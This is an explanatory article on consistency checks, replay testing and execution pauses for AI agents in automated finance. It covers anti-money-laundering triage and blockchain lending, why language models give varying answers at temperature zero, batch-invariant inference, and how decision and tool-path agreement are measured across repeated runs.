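# Consistency checks and execution pauses for AI decisions in automated finance

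## What is a consistency check on an automated financial decision?

A consistency check on an automated financial decision compares the decision with another that should match it or have a known relation to it. Banks, trading firms and lenders on blockchains increasingly act on the outputs of AI models and other automated engines, often when nobody can yet look up the right answer. An overly generous lending limit is discovered only after the market has fallen, and a wrongly dismissed money-laundering alert only if investigators later uncover the laundering. A second decision on the same case is usually much easier to get than the right answer. If the two decisions should match but don't, at least one is wrong, and the institution can hold the transaction while somebody finds out which.

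### Two automated protocols

An automated financial protocol is a set of rules, written into an institution's software or a blockchain program, that moves money or changes financial terms without a person approving each step.

Most banks monitor payments by running fixed rules over their customers' transactions. The rules raise an alert when an amount, count or pattern looks unusual, and analysts then review the alerts by hand. *JevRisk* (2026), a paper on rating customers' risk with a language model, notes that most alerts turn out to be false positives. Banks have begun to give agents part of the triage, which is the work of deciding which alerts deserve attention.

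An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions. Most of the agents discussed here are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. The model acts by making tool calls. In each call, it writes a structured request, such as the name of a lookup and a customer's number, and the surrounding software runs the request and returns the result. The model then makes another call or gives its answer. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, set up a synthetic version of the triage job at IBM. The agent receives an alert, can call tools for a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, and must return the label "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate".

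Commercial versions exist. FIS (2026), which supplies software to banks, announced in May that it was building a financial-crime agent with the AI developer Anthropic. The agent gathers evidence from a bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of money laundering and puts the riskiest cases in front of an investigator, who makes every decision. By October FIS had launched it for all US banks, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026). Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026) reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts. This arrangement is not an automated protocol while a person makes every decision, but it becomes one when the label "dismiss" closes an alert without a person's decision. Some banks already automate neighbouring steps. A large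 bank described in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), scores each account application and then passes it, rejects it or refers it to a person.

Lending on a blockchain goes further. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger which runs as written whenever a transaction calls it. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026) studies Aave, the largest lending protocol of this kind, whose contracts held about $34 billion in July 2025. Its borrowers are anonymous, so lenders cannot check their credit history or take them to court. Each borrower must instead lock up crypto assets worth more than the loan as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, outsiders may repay part of the debt and take the corresponding collateral plus a bonus. This forced sale is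 called a liquidation. A bank's loan officer might wait for a price to recover, but the contract has no such discretion. According to Aave's *Health Factor*, liquidators often run automated bots that race to be first.

A smart contract cannot read market prices outside its own blockchain, so it relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data, and uses the oracle's price directly in its calculations. Morpho, a lending protocol, multiplies the amount of collateral by the oracle price and divides the debt by the result to get the loan-to-value ratio. Each market has a fixed maximum ratio, which is 86% in one of Morpho's examples. If a hypothetical loan of $1,600 is backed by ten tokens with an oracle price of $200 each, the collateral is worth $2,000, the ratio is 80%, and the loan is safe. At an oracle price of $180, the ratio is 88.9%, and liquidators can step in whether the market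 has really fallen or the oracle has delivered a wrong price. In March 2026, the automated controls of Aave, another lending protocol, failed when its risk agent set an inconsistent price limit.

### The parts of a check

Every consistency check needs something to compare the decision with, a way to measure the difference, and a rule for what happens when the difference is too large.

A consistency check can compare a decision with an earlier run of the same agent, another agent's answer, a decision from last month, or the decision on a deliberately altered version of the case. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) make small, plausible changes to a money-laundering alert and check whether the recommendation and its stated reasons change coherently. If someone adds a sanctions match to an alert and the agent moves from "escalate" to "dismiss", the two decisions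 are inconsistent, even if nobody knows the correct label for the original alert.

The measure of consistency depends on the kind of decision. Two labels either match or they don't, while two amounts of money can differ by 1% or by half. For agents, a check can compare the final answers alone or the tool calls that led to them, and this choice can change the result. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two models repeatedly in July 2026. Each model's runs matched on about 95% of decisions but on only about half of the full sequences of tool calls.

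The mildest response to a failed check is a log entry. A stricter system may refer the decision to a person, keep the previous value, or block the single action (a gate). The most drastic response halts a whole market or protocol function (a circuit breaker). Designers can get the comparison right and still choose the wrong response, because a pause also has drawbacks.

### One borrowing limit, three comparisons

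The choice of reference determines what a consistency check tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lending protocol accepts a token as collateral, and an agent sets the total amount that users may borrow against it. The protocol's policy is to set this limit at a quarter of the token's average daily trading volume, so that liquidators can sell seized tokens without pushing the price much lower. A real agent would weigh more than one figure. On Monday the data show an average volume of $40 million a day, so the limit is $10 million. The operators tolerate differences of up to 10%.

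| Comparison | Held fixed | Free to vary | Invented results | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, run again | Data, model, instructions, tools | Chance variation in the run | $10m four times, $13m once | 30% |
| Different agents, same case | Data and policy | The model or its design | $10m, $10m, $6m | 40% |
| The same agent, at another time | The task and policy | The data, and perhaps the model | Monday $10m, Thursday $5m | 50% |

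All the gaps exceed the tolerance, but they call for different inquiries.

A replay means running the same case again under stated conditions and comparing the records. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing oversight of trading algorithms assumes that once a firm has approved a version, identical inputs should lead to identical actions until the firm deliberately installs a new one. Language-model agents do not reliably behave this way. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a list of candidates with probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses something other than the most likely candidate; at zero, it should always choose the most likely one. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so the same seed should produce the same draws. Operators who want repeatable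 answers usually set the temperature to zero and fix the seed, but Khatchadourian warns that a seed does not guarantee exact repetition, either on a remote service or on one's own machine.

In the example, four of the five runs gave the same limit, so decision agreement, the share of runs that return the most common answer, is 80%. All five used Monday's data, so a change in the market cannot explain the fifth result. Perhaps the agent averaged the volume over a different period. If the agent instead fetches live figures on each run, the volume may change between runs, and a different limit could then come from the agent, the data or both. Khatchadourian therefore separates live reruns from controlled ones, in which the experimenter freezes the environment or fixes the tools' responses in advance.

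When different agents assess the same case, a gap between their answers may reveal something about the case. Suppose the agent that answered $6 million left out one exchange because the trades there looked fake. That agent may well be right, but a majority vote would discard its answer. The other two may agree only because neither checked where the trades took place.

The fall from $10 million on Monday to $5 million on Thursday has two possible explanations. Trading volume may have dropped to $20 million a day, in which case the agent has applied the policy correctly. Or volume may be the same and the agent may have changed, which is a case of drift. Drift can happen without any action by the operator because, as Ren and colleagues note, vendors update the models they host, and the version a firm approved may no longer be the one running. The operators can tell which explanation is right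 by giving the agent Monday's data again on Thursday. If it still returns $10 million, the market has changed, but if it returns $5 million, the agent has. They need to have kept Monday's data and to repeat the test several times, since the replay on Monday produced one stray answer in five.

### Consistency and correctness

Now suppose the data feed in the example counts every trade twice. The true volume is $20 million a day, so the limit should be $5 million, but the agent returns $10 million on every run. Other agents using the same feed also return $10 million, as does the original agent on Tuesday. The results all match, but the protocol lets users borrow twice as much as its policy allows.

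Khatchadourian notes in an appendix to *Replayable Financial Agents* that a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement. The fault may also lie in the agent rather than the data. *DFAH-Bench* observes that an agent may repeat a decision because it repeatedly overlooks the same fact. More runs do not help with such errors, since each run has the same fault. To find the double counting, someone has to bring in evidence from outside the loop, such as the exchanges' own volume figures.

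The opposite mistake is to treat every change as a fault. Say the operators repair the feed on Wednesday. The agent now reads the correct volume and cuts the limit from $10 million to $5 million. This is its first correct decision of the week, but it differs from Tuesday's by 50%. If the rule is to keep the previous value whenever the gap is too large, the check will keep the wrong limit in place. A reviewer would want to know what changed in the inputs between the two decisions, and the size of the gap doesn't show that.

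Whether a disagreement proves an error also depends on how many answers the policy allows. When the policy allows only one, as the rule of a quarter does, two different limits on identical data mean that at least one is wrong. Many financial judgments allow a range of answers. If any limit between $9 million and $11 million would be defensible, an agent whose limits vary within this range has made no error, and a tolerance tighter than the range will keep flagging acceptable decisions.

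### False alarms and missed errors

A check can raise a false alarm by stopping a sound decision, like the corrected limit on Wednesday, or miss an error by letting a faulty decision through, like the limit based on double-counted volume. A looser tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. At 35%, the stray limit of $13 million would have gone through, while at 1%, rounding differences might stop the agent. No tolerance would have caught the double counting, because there was no gap to measure.

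False alarms can outnumber real catches even when a check performs fairly well, because most decisions are sound. For example, if 100 of 10,000 decisions are faulty, a check that catches 80 of them and wrongly stops 5% of the sound decisions will produce 575 stops, of which 495, about six in seven, are false alarms. Reviewers who see this ratio every day may stop looking closely. At one bank in the HKMA publication, too many false positives from older rule-based monitoring caused what the bank called alert fatigue and increased the risk of missing important signals.

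A better measure can reduce both kinds of failure, whereas changing the tolerance reduces one but increases the other. Another bank in the same publication replaced its static rules with a model that uses transactions, customer profiles and earlier suspicious activity. The bank reported that false positives fell by 60% and that it detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. These are the bank's own figures and concern crime detection, but the same logic applies to a consistency check. In the borrowing example, a check that compares the change in the limit with the change in trading volume would accept a fall that follows the market and stop one that does not.

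How strict a check should be depends on the harm done by false alarms and missed errors. For a bank, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and may delay an honest customer's payment. In blockchain lending, a missed error can cost a borrower a substantial part of their collateral. Chiu and Danisman estimate that losses in ordinary liquidations on Aave, including penalties and missed price recoveries, can reach 10–30% of the liquidated value. Blocking an update can also be risky there, because the old limit stays in force and users can keep borrowing against it.

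## Why does the same model give different answers to the same input?

In the borrowing example, the agent ran five times on Monday's data and once returned $13 million instead of $10 million. The model may have picked a word at random, the computer may have rounded its calculations differently, or the software around the model may have supplied different documents or figures. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first cause.

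### Random sampling

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model calculates new scores for the candidates, and these scores determine the candidates' probabilities. Suppose the agent is about to write the limit, and "10" has a probability of 80% and "13" a probability of 20%. Software that picks tokens at random according to these probabilities will write "13" in about one run in five. At temperature zero, it will write "10" every time, as long as the scores stay the same.

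A fixed seed makes the random draws repeat. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, part of the documentation for an open-source program that runs language models on servers, explains how operators can use seeds to get repeatable answers even above temperature zero. The probabilities must also stay the same, because a draw close to the boundary between two candidates can select the other candidate if the boundary moves. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so the seed has no effect.

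Sometimes the temperature setting never reaches the model. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian found that the logs for two Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. His July 2026 tests of two newer models, reported in *DFAH-Bench*, sent no sampling settings at all, so ordinary sampling may explain some of the variation in those results.

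### Rounding and the order of addition

Even without random draws, the scores can change slightly from run to run. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

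*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. A program added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different results.

A language model performs a vast number of such sums for each token. The rounding errors usually don't matter, because one candidate is well ahead of the others. But when two candidates are almost tied, an error can put the other one first, and the model then continues its answer from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this effect is especially large in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A small difference in an early step can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

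### Other users' traffic

Rounding would cause no variation if the computer always added in the same order. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but the calculations that produce a model's answer normally don't depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that this timing changes the order of addition. Its engineers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

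A model's answer can depend on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and chooses the fastest way to divide up the work for a batch of that size. Suppose one request involves adding 1,000 numbers. In a large batch, there is enough work to keep every core busy, so one core can add all 1,000. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the server may give 250 numbers to each of four cores and then add the four subtotals. This changes the order of addition and possibly the rounding. A bank that submits the same alert at midnight and at noon can therefore get two different answers, even at temperature zero.

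Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on an open version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but an exact text comparison counts them as different.

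Much of the variation in wording may leave the decision unchanged. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The load changed the text on 790 problems for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and on 484 for a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. It changed the final answer on only 33 and 16 problems, or 2.5% and 1.2%. If these rates also held for money-laundering alerts, between 120 and 250 of every 10,000 decisions would depend on server load.

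### Batch-invariant computation

The remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order, regardless of the other requests. *CoRun* (2026) calls a calculation batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch and what else the batch contains. In the example of 1,000 numbers, the server could always cut the list into pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The model, prompt and temperature were the same as before, so this is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation.

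As of late 2026, two open-source serving programs offer batch-invariant modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that is still in beta and runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. SGLang has a similar mode, which is off by default. Whoever runs the server has to switch the mode on, so a bank can do this for an open model on its own machines but depends on the provider for a hosted model.

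Fixing the order of addition often slows a model down, which gives providers a reason not to do it. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with vLLM's normal settings. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is still about 62% slower than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode.

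Later tests found larger slowdowns. Xin and colleagues found that, under several kinds of traffic, the time per output token rose to between 1.6 and 6.3 times normal in SGLang's mode and between 2.8 and 10.3 times in vLLM's. The worst results came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. One customer's need for repeatability can also slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why, as of January 2026, operators largely confined such modes to debugging and verification.

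The slowdown from preventing this variation is shrinking, at least in research systems. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast calculations are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the server's choice among them. Their system fixes that choice in advance for the expected traffic and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal settings. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in its tests. With overheads this small, speed would no longer be a good reason to let other users' traffic affect a bank's decisions.

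The batch-invariance guarantee given by Xin and colleagues, however, holds only for one model on one deployment with the same fixed choices. A different type or number of GPUs, or a new software version, can change the rounding again. An auditor who reruns a decision two years later on newer machines may get a different text even though both servers are batch-invariant.

### Retrieved documents and live tools

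Sometimes the model receives different input even though the user asks the same question. Many financial systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If two passages have the same relevance score, the search may return them in either order, or return either one if there is room for only one. The prompt can therefore differ between runs, and no temperature or seed setting can correct for that.

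In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) removed this source of variation by sorting the retrieved passages of company reports by relevance score, then by section priority, then by two identifying numbers that break any remaining ties. Sorting cannot help if the search returns different passages or the documents have changed, so they also record the version of the document collection with each run.

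It is not clear how much retrieval order matters in practice. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute drift in their earlier runs at temperature zero to retrieval order and batching. But their appendix reports, without giving figures, that different retrieval orders had no effect on consistency at temperature zero. Sorting takes little effort and makes the input easier to reproduce, but their paper does not establish that it makes the answers more consistent.

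Live tools can also change the input between runs. A tester can keep the data the same by replaying the tools' responses from the first run, but Khatchadourian warns that a list of saved responses is not enough, because the agent may make different tool calls the second time. The tester needs a rule for calls that have no saved response. If the tools can change data, such as an account's status, the tester also has to reset the data before each run.

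### The IBM output-drift study

Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, tested how repeatable such controls make financial work. They gave five models three tasks at two temperatures and ran each combination 16 times, for 480 runs in all. In the retrieval task, the models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and had to cite their sources. In the summary task, they wrote short client messages with a required disclaimer. In the third task, they translated requests such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" into SQL, the standard database query language, and the software ran the queries on an invented database.

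The researchers mainly measured the share of outputs that were identical, meaning that the normalised edit distance between them was zero. This distance is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. It is a poor measure of how serious a difference is. Changing "$1.00M" to "$1.05M" gives a distance of 1/6, or 0.17, while changing "Losses rose" to "Losses increased" gives 6/16, or 0.38, although only the first changes a fact.

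For this reason, the researchers also measured factual drift, which occurs when two outputs cite different sources or when their numbers differ by more than a tolerance. They set the tolerance at 5%, which they link to materiality, the accounting term for a difference large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. But their formula tests whether the absolute difference between the numbers exceeds 0.05, not whether they differ by more than 5%. In the SQL task, a query's result passes if it is within 5% of the known total, so $96 million passes when the true total is $100 million.

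The table gives the share of identical outputs. The model sizes are those in the paper.

| Model | Parameters | Retrieval, temperature 0 | Retrieval, temperature 0.2 | SQL, temperature 0 | Summary, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | over 40 billion | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 87.5% |
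| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Four of the five models wrote identical SQL on every run, both at temperature zero and at 0.2. There are probably few natural ways to write a query for a simple total, so one token is far more likely than the others at each step. A request to list Citigroup's main risk factors allows many wordings, and the retrieval answers varied much more. The fifth model, GPT-OSS-120B, was the exception on every task. At temperature zero, only 12.5% of its outputs were identical (two runs in 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%). On SQL, that share rose to 31.3% at temperature 0.2, although the extra randomness should have lowered it.

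The researchers' controls at temperature zero included fixed seeds, sorted passages and output format checks. They tried five seeds and found no change, as expected when there are no random draws. For real deployments, they also recommend testing on two providers before launch, requiring several runs to agree on high-stakes decisions, and logging every prompt, output and setting. They did not report results with each control switched off in turn, so a bank cannot tell from the study which controls are worth paying for.

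### Are larger models less repeatable?

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less repeatable, and recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. They also suggest that the inconsistency at 120 billion parameters, which no configuration they tried could remove, is a property of the model's architecture. The gap between 16 identical runs out of 16 and two out of 16 is much too large to be chance, but the five models differ in more than size.

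Each model comes from a different family, so the study does not compare small and large versions of the same design. The researchers ran Qwen on a local machine and the other four on IBM's cloud service. Granite was perfectly consistent on that service, so cloud hosting alone does not cause variation, but the service may not have run every model with the same software or under the same load. Hosting can greatly affect GPT-OSS-120B's results. Willison (2025) reported that its scores on a maths test differed between providers, some of which later fixed their set-ups. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, unlike the two small models, and rounding errors are more likely to change a word somewhere in its longer outputs.

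Even the meaning of "larger" is uncertain here. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token. Counting only the parameters used per token, it is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. The ranking does not always follow size either, since Llama gave identical retrieval answers more often than the smaller Mistral model.

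Other experiments separate some of these factors. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian ran Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-OSS-120B, locally at temperature zero with the same seed. Over eight runs per case, Qwen returned the same decision every time on 100% of the compliance cases and 94% of the data-repair cases, against 86% and 84% for GPT-OSS-20B. The difference remained when both models ran locally, which suggests that it comes from the model family or the way the software handles that family. Xin and colleagues ran both their models on the same type and number of GPUs, and the one with 70 billion parameters was more stable than the one with 30 billion. This is evidence against a general rule that larger models are less repeatable, but it does not show that they are more repeatable, because the two models also differ in design.

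Large models can give repeatable answers. After making the calculations batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters, about twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B has. vLLM's developers also list GPT-OSS-120B among the models they have tested successfully in batch-invariant mode. A bank that rejected large models because of the IBM results might give up a more capable model when it only needed to change how the server ran it.

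The 100% figure for the small models needs the same caution. With 16 identical runs out of 16, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 80.6%, so the true deviation rate could be almost one run in five. Small samples also make the figures vary widely. At temperature 0.2, Qwen's share of identical retrieval answers was 56% with one request at a time, 94% with four and 56% with 16. The project's website, IBM Client Engineering's *Research Papers*, lists Qwen's share at temperature zero as 93.75%, one run fewer than the paper's 100%. To rule out a deviation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a bank would need about 300 independent runs without a deviation, under the server traffic it expects in daily use.

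## What has to match before two runs count as the same decision?

A bank that plans 300 test runs must first decide what counts as a deviation. Two runs may both dismiss a money-laundering alert even though only one searched the sanctions list. A check that compares tool calls would catch this difference, but one that compares only the labels would miss it. The same agent can therefore look very consistent on one comparison and erratic on another.

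### Levels of comparison

Each run leaves a final decision and a tool path, which is the ordered list of the agent's tool calls. A check can compare only which tools the agent used, or also the order of the calls, their arguments (the inputs the agent gave, such as the name to search for) and the results they returned. For each comparison, the last column of the table gives an invented example of a difference it would miss.

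| What the check compares | Two runs match when | A difference it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Both return the same label | Only one run searched the sanctions list |
| Set of tools | Both used the same tools, in any order | One run searched the list first, the other last |
| Order of tools | Both called the same tools in the same order | One run searched for the account holder, the other for the payee |
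| Order and arguments | The inputs to each call also match | The sanctions list gained a name between the runs |
| Order, arguments and results | The returned data also match | The agent drew different conclusions from the same data |

Two runs that match on one path comparison also match on every less detailed one. For example, runs that called tools in the same order with the same arguments must have used the same set of tools. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because the same set of tools can be used in a different order or on different people.

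Comparing the results as well makes no difference if the data are frozen and each tool always returns the same result for the same input. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tried the comparison with and without results, and both versions grouped the runs identically on every case. With live tools, the results matter because they may be the only sign that the sanctions list changed between runs. Comparing only the results is a weaker test than comparing the full path, because searches for two different people can both return "no match".

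The software also needs a rule for trivial differences. Agents usually write arguments as lists of labelled values, such as a name and a country, and their order doesn't matter. Khatchadourian's software sorts the labels and removes extra spaces before it compares two calls. It still treats the number 10 and the text "10" as different, since a tool may handle them differently.

Two runs can match on the final decision but not on the tool names, or vice versa. An agent can reach "dismiss" by several routes. It can also make the same calls twice and then choose a different label, because the model still has to generate its final answer. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B called the tools in the same order on every run for 92% of the 50 compliance alerts, but returned the same decision on every run for only 86%, so the decision changed on at least three alerts where the tool order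 did not.

Even the full path may not determine the decision. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested this with an agent that plays a doctor. The researchers kept everything in completed runs up to the final diagnosis, then had the model write that last step ten more times. The path mostly, but not entirely, determined whether the diagnosis was right.

Order needs a separate check because agents can use similar tools in a different order. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) moved the description of a software fault from the agent's instructions to a mock issue tracker, which the agent had to look up. On a scale where 1 means identical, one agent scored 0.931 for how often it used each tool but only 0.549 for the order in which it used them. For a financial agent, order can matter if something interrupts the run, a risk that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) mentions.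 If an agent repairs a price record before validating the repair, a crash between the two steps leaves an unvalidated price in the database.

### Unanimity and agreement

Once a bank has chosen a level of comparison, it needs a way to turn many runs into one number. Suppose it runs each case N times. For a single case, agreement is:

agreement = (number of runs with the most common result) / N

If the result is the final decision, this is decision agreement. If it is the tool path, at whichever level of detail the bank has chosen, it is path agreement. The bank then averages the figure over its cases. Unanimity is stricter:

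unanimity = (number of cases on which all N runs match) / (number of cases)

If seven of eight runs dismiss an alert and one escalates it, decision agreement on that alert is 87.5%, but the alert does not count as unanimous.

*Replayable Financial Agents* defines agreement slightly differently, as the share of runs that match the first one. This suits an auditor, who starts from one recorded decision and wants to know whether it would happen again. If the first run was the one that escalated the alert, agreement is only one in eight, counting the run itself, even though the most common decision accounts for 87.5% of runs.

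Unanimity depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose an agent returns one label with probability 0.9 and a second with probability 0.1, independently on each run. All N runs match if they all return the first label or all return the second, so the probability of unanimity is:

0.9^N + 0.1^N

This gives a unanimity rate of 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. An operator who tested three runs per case in March and eight in June would see the rate fall by 30 percentage points, even though the agent had not changed.

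Other measures avoid most of this problem. Raj and colleagues average the similarity of every pair of runs. When two runs can only match or differ, this average is the share of pairs that match. Its expected value in the example is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, however many runs there are.

| Expected value for the same agent | Three runs | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 73% | 43% |
| Decision agreement | 91% | 90% |
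| Matching pairs | 82% | 82% |

More runs make the estimate more precise but do not change the expected share of matching pairs. Unanimity is still useful when a single deviation would be serious, as long as everyone reports the number of runs and compares only figures based on the same number.

Before calculating any of these measures, the tester must make sure the runs are comparable. Khatchadourian's replay protocol requires the same cases, model, provider, tool definitions, instructions, sampling settings and limits on run length. It also requires a complete record of every run. If one run's record lacks a required part, the protocol drops the whole case rather than calculating agreement from the remaining runs.

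### Repeated decisions, changing tools

Khatchadourian applied unanimity to 2,957 runs on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. In the first, the agent triages money-laundering alerts. In the second, called data operations, it receives a faulty financial record, such as one with a negative price or a missing security identifier. It can look up reference data and past repairs, and must decide whether to fix the record automatically, escalate it to a person or quarantine it.

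The table gives the share of cases in which every run matched. "Tools" means the order of tool names, because the records for these runs did not include arguments.

| Model | Runs per case | Triage: decision | Triage: tools | Data operations: decision | Data operations: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
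| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 44 triage cases, and Claude Opus 4 only 25 data-operations cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 shows the largest gap between repeating a decision and repeating the order of tools used to reach it. On data operations, it repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its tool order on only 26%. So on at least 29 of the 50 cases, the decision stayed the same while the tool order changed. *DFAH-Bench* reports path agreement of 67.3% for the model on this task. Combined with the 26%, this implies that on 12 cases all three runs used different orders. Some of this variation may come from ordinary sampling at the provider's default temperature.

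The unequal numbers of runs make it hard to compare models in the table. GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4 both have 84% unanimity for their data-operations decisions, but unanimity required eight matching runs for GPT-OSS-20B and only three for Sonnet 4. Decision agreement was 98.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 94.7% for Sonnet 4. In each of GPT-OSS-20B's eight split cases, only one of the eight runs differed from the rest.

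The different run counts do not explain why the small models had steadier paths. Khatchadourian drew 500 random sets of three runs per case from the eight-run data, and the typical gap between decision agreement and path agreement stayed between 0 and 0.3 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap averaged 21 points across the two tasks.

Repeated decisions are less impressive when an agent gives nearly every case the same label. Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" on 49 of the 50 data-operations cases, but the task's author had assigned that label to only five. An agent that quarantined everything without reading it would have perfect decision agreement. The software may have added to the number of "quarantine" decisions, because when it could not read an agent's answer, it could fill in the last label on the task's list, and the paper lists "quarantine" last. It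 did not record when it did this, so nobody can now tell how often it happened. The software for the later tests rejects unreadable answers instead.

Path agreement has a similar weakness. Granite 3.3 never called a tool in the triage task, so its path was always empty and its path unanimity was 100%. *DFAH-Bench* leaves such models out of its main analysis, which covers eight others. Tool order varied in 122 (19.5%) of the 627 model-case combinations with a unanimous decision. When Khatchadourian added two models that made no tool calls, the share fell to 15.4%, although no agent's behaviour had changed.

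### Withdrawn results

*Replayable Financial Agents*, which first appeared in January 2026, drew broader conclusions in an earlier version. That version had a third task, in which agents checked proposed trades against a portfolio's limits, and it pooled results across tasks to test whether repeatability correlated with accuracy. Khatchadourian later found that the portfolio task's totals, labels and explanations contradicted one another, and the revised paper no longer uses that task as evidence.

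It also withdraws the conclusions drawn from the correlation between repeatability and accuracy, which was −0.11 across 21 model-task pairs. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.49 to 0.31, so the data were compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. Seven of the 21 pairs came from the faulty task. The result therefore could not show that repeatability and accuracy are unrelated, or that a bank has to trade one for the other.

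In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues still cite the older figures, which come from more than 4,700 runs on three tasks. They report that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were nearly perfectly repeatable but only 20–42% accurate, and that leading models were 50–96% repeatable. The 20%, 50% and 96% figures all come from the portfolio task. On the other two tasks, the leading models' decisions were unanimous on 64–94% of cases. Accuracy on those two tasks means agreement with labels that the task's author assigned, which independent experts have not checked.

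### The same tools, different evidence

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same two tasks, three times per case. This time the records included arguments and results. Ten of the 600 runs had incomplete records, each on a different case. The protocol excluded all three runs of each affected case, which left 570 runs. The table gives average agreement over the remaining cases.

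| What the check compares | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order and arguments | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Results alone | 54.3% | 56.9% |

Agreement on full paths cannot fall below 33% with three runs, because one run counts as the most common result even if all three differ. Claude Sonnet 5's average of 45.0% therefore means that all three full paths matched in at most about 18% of its cases. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the maximum is about 27%.

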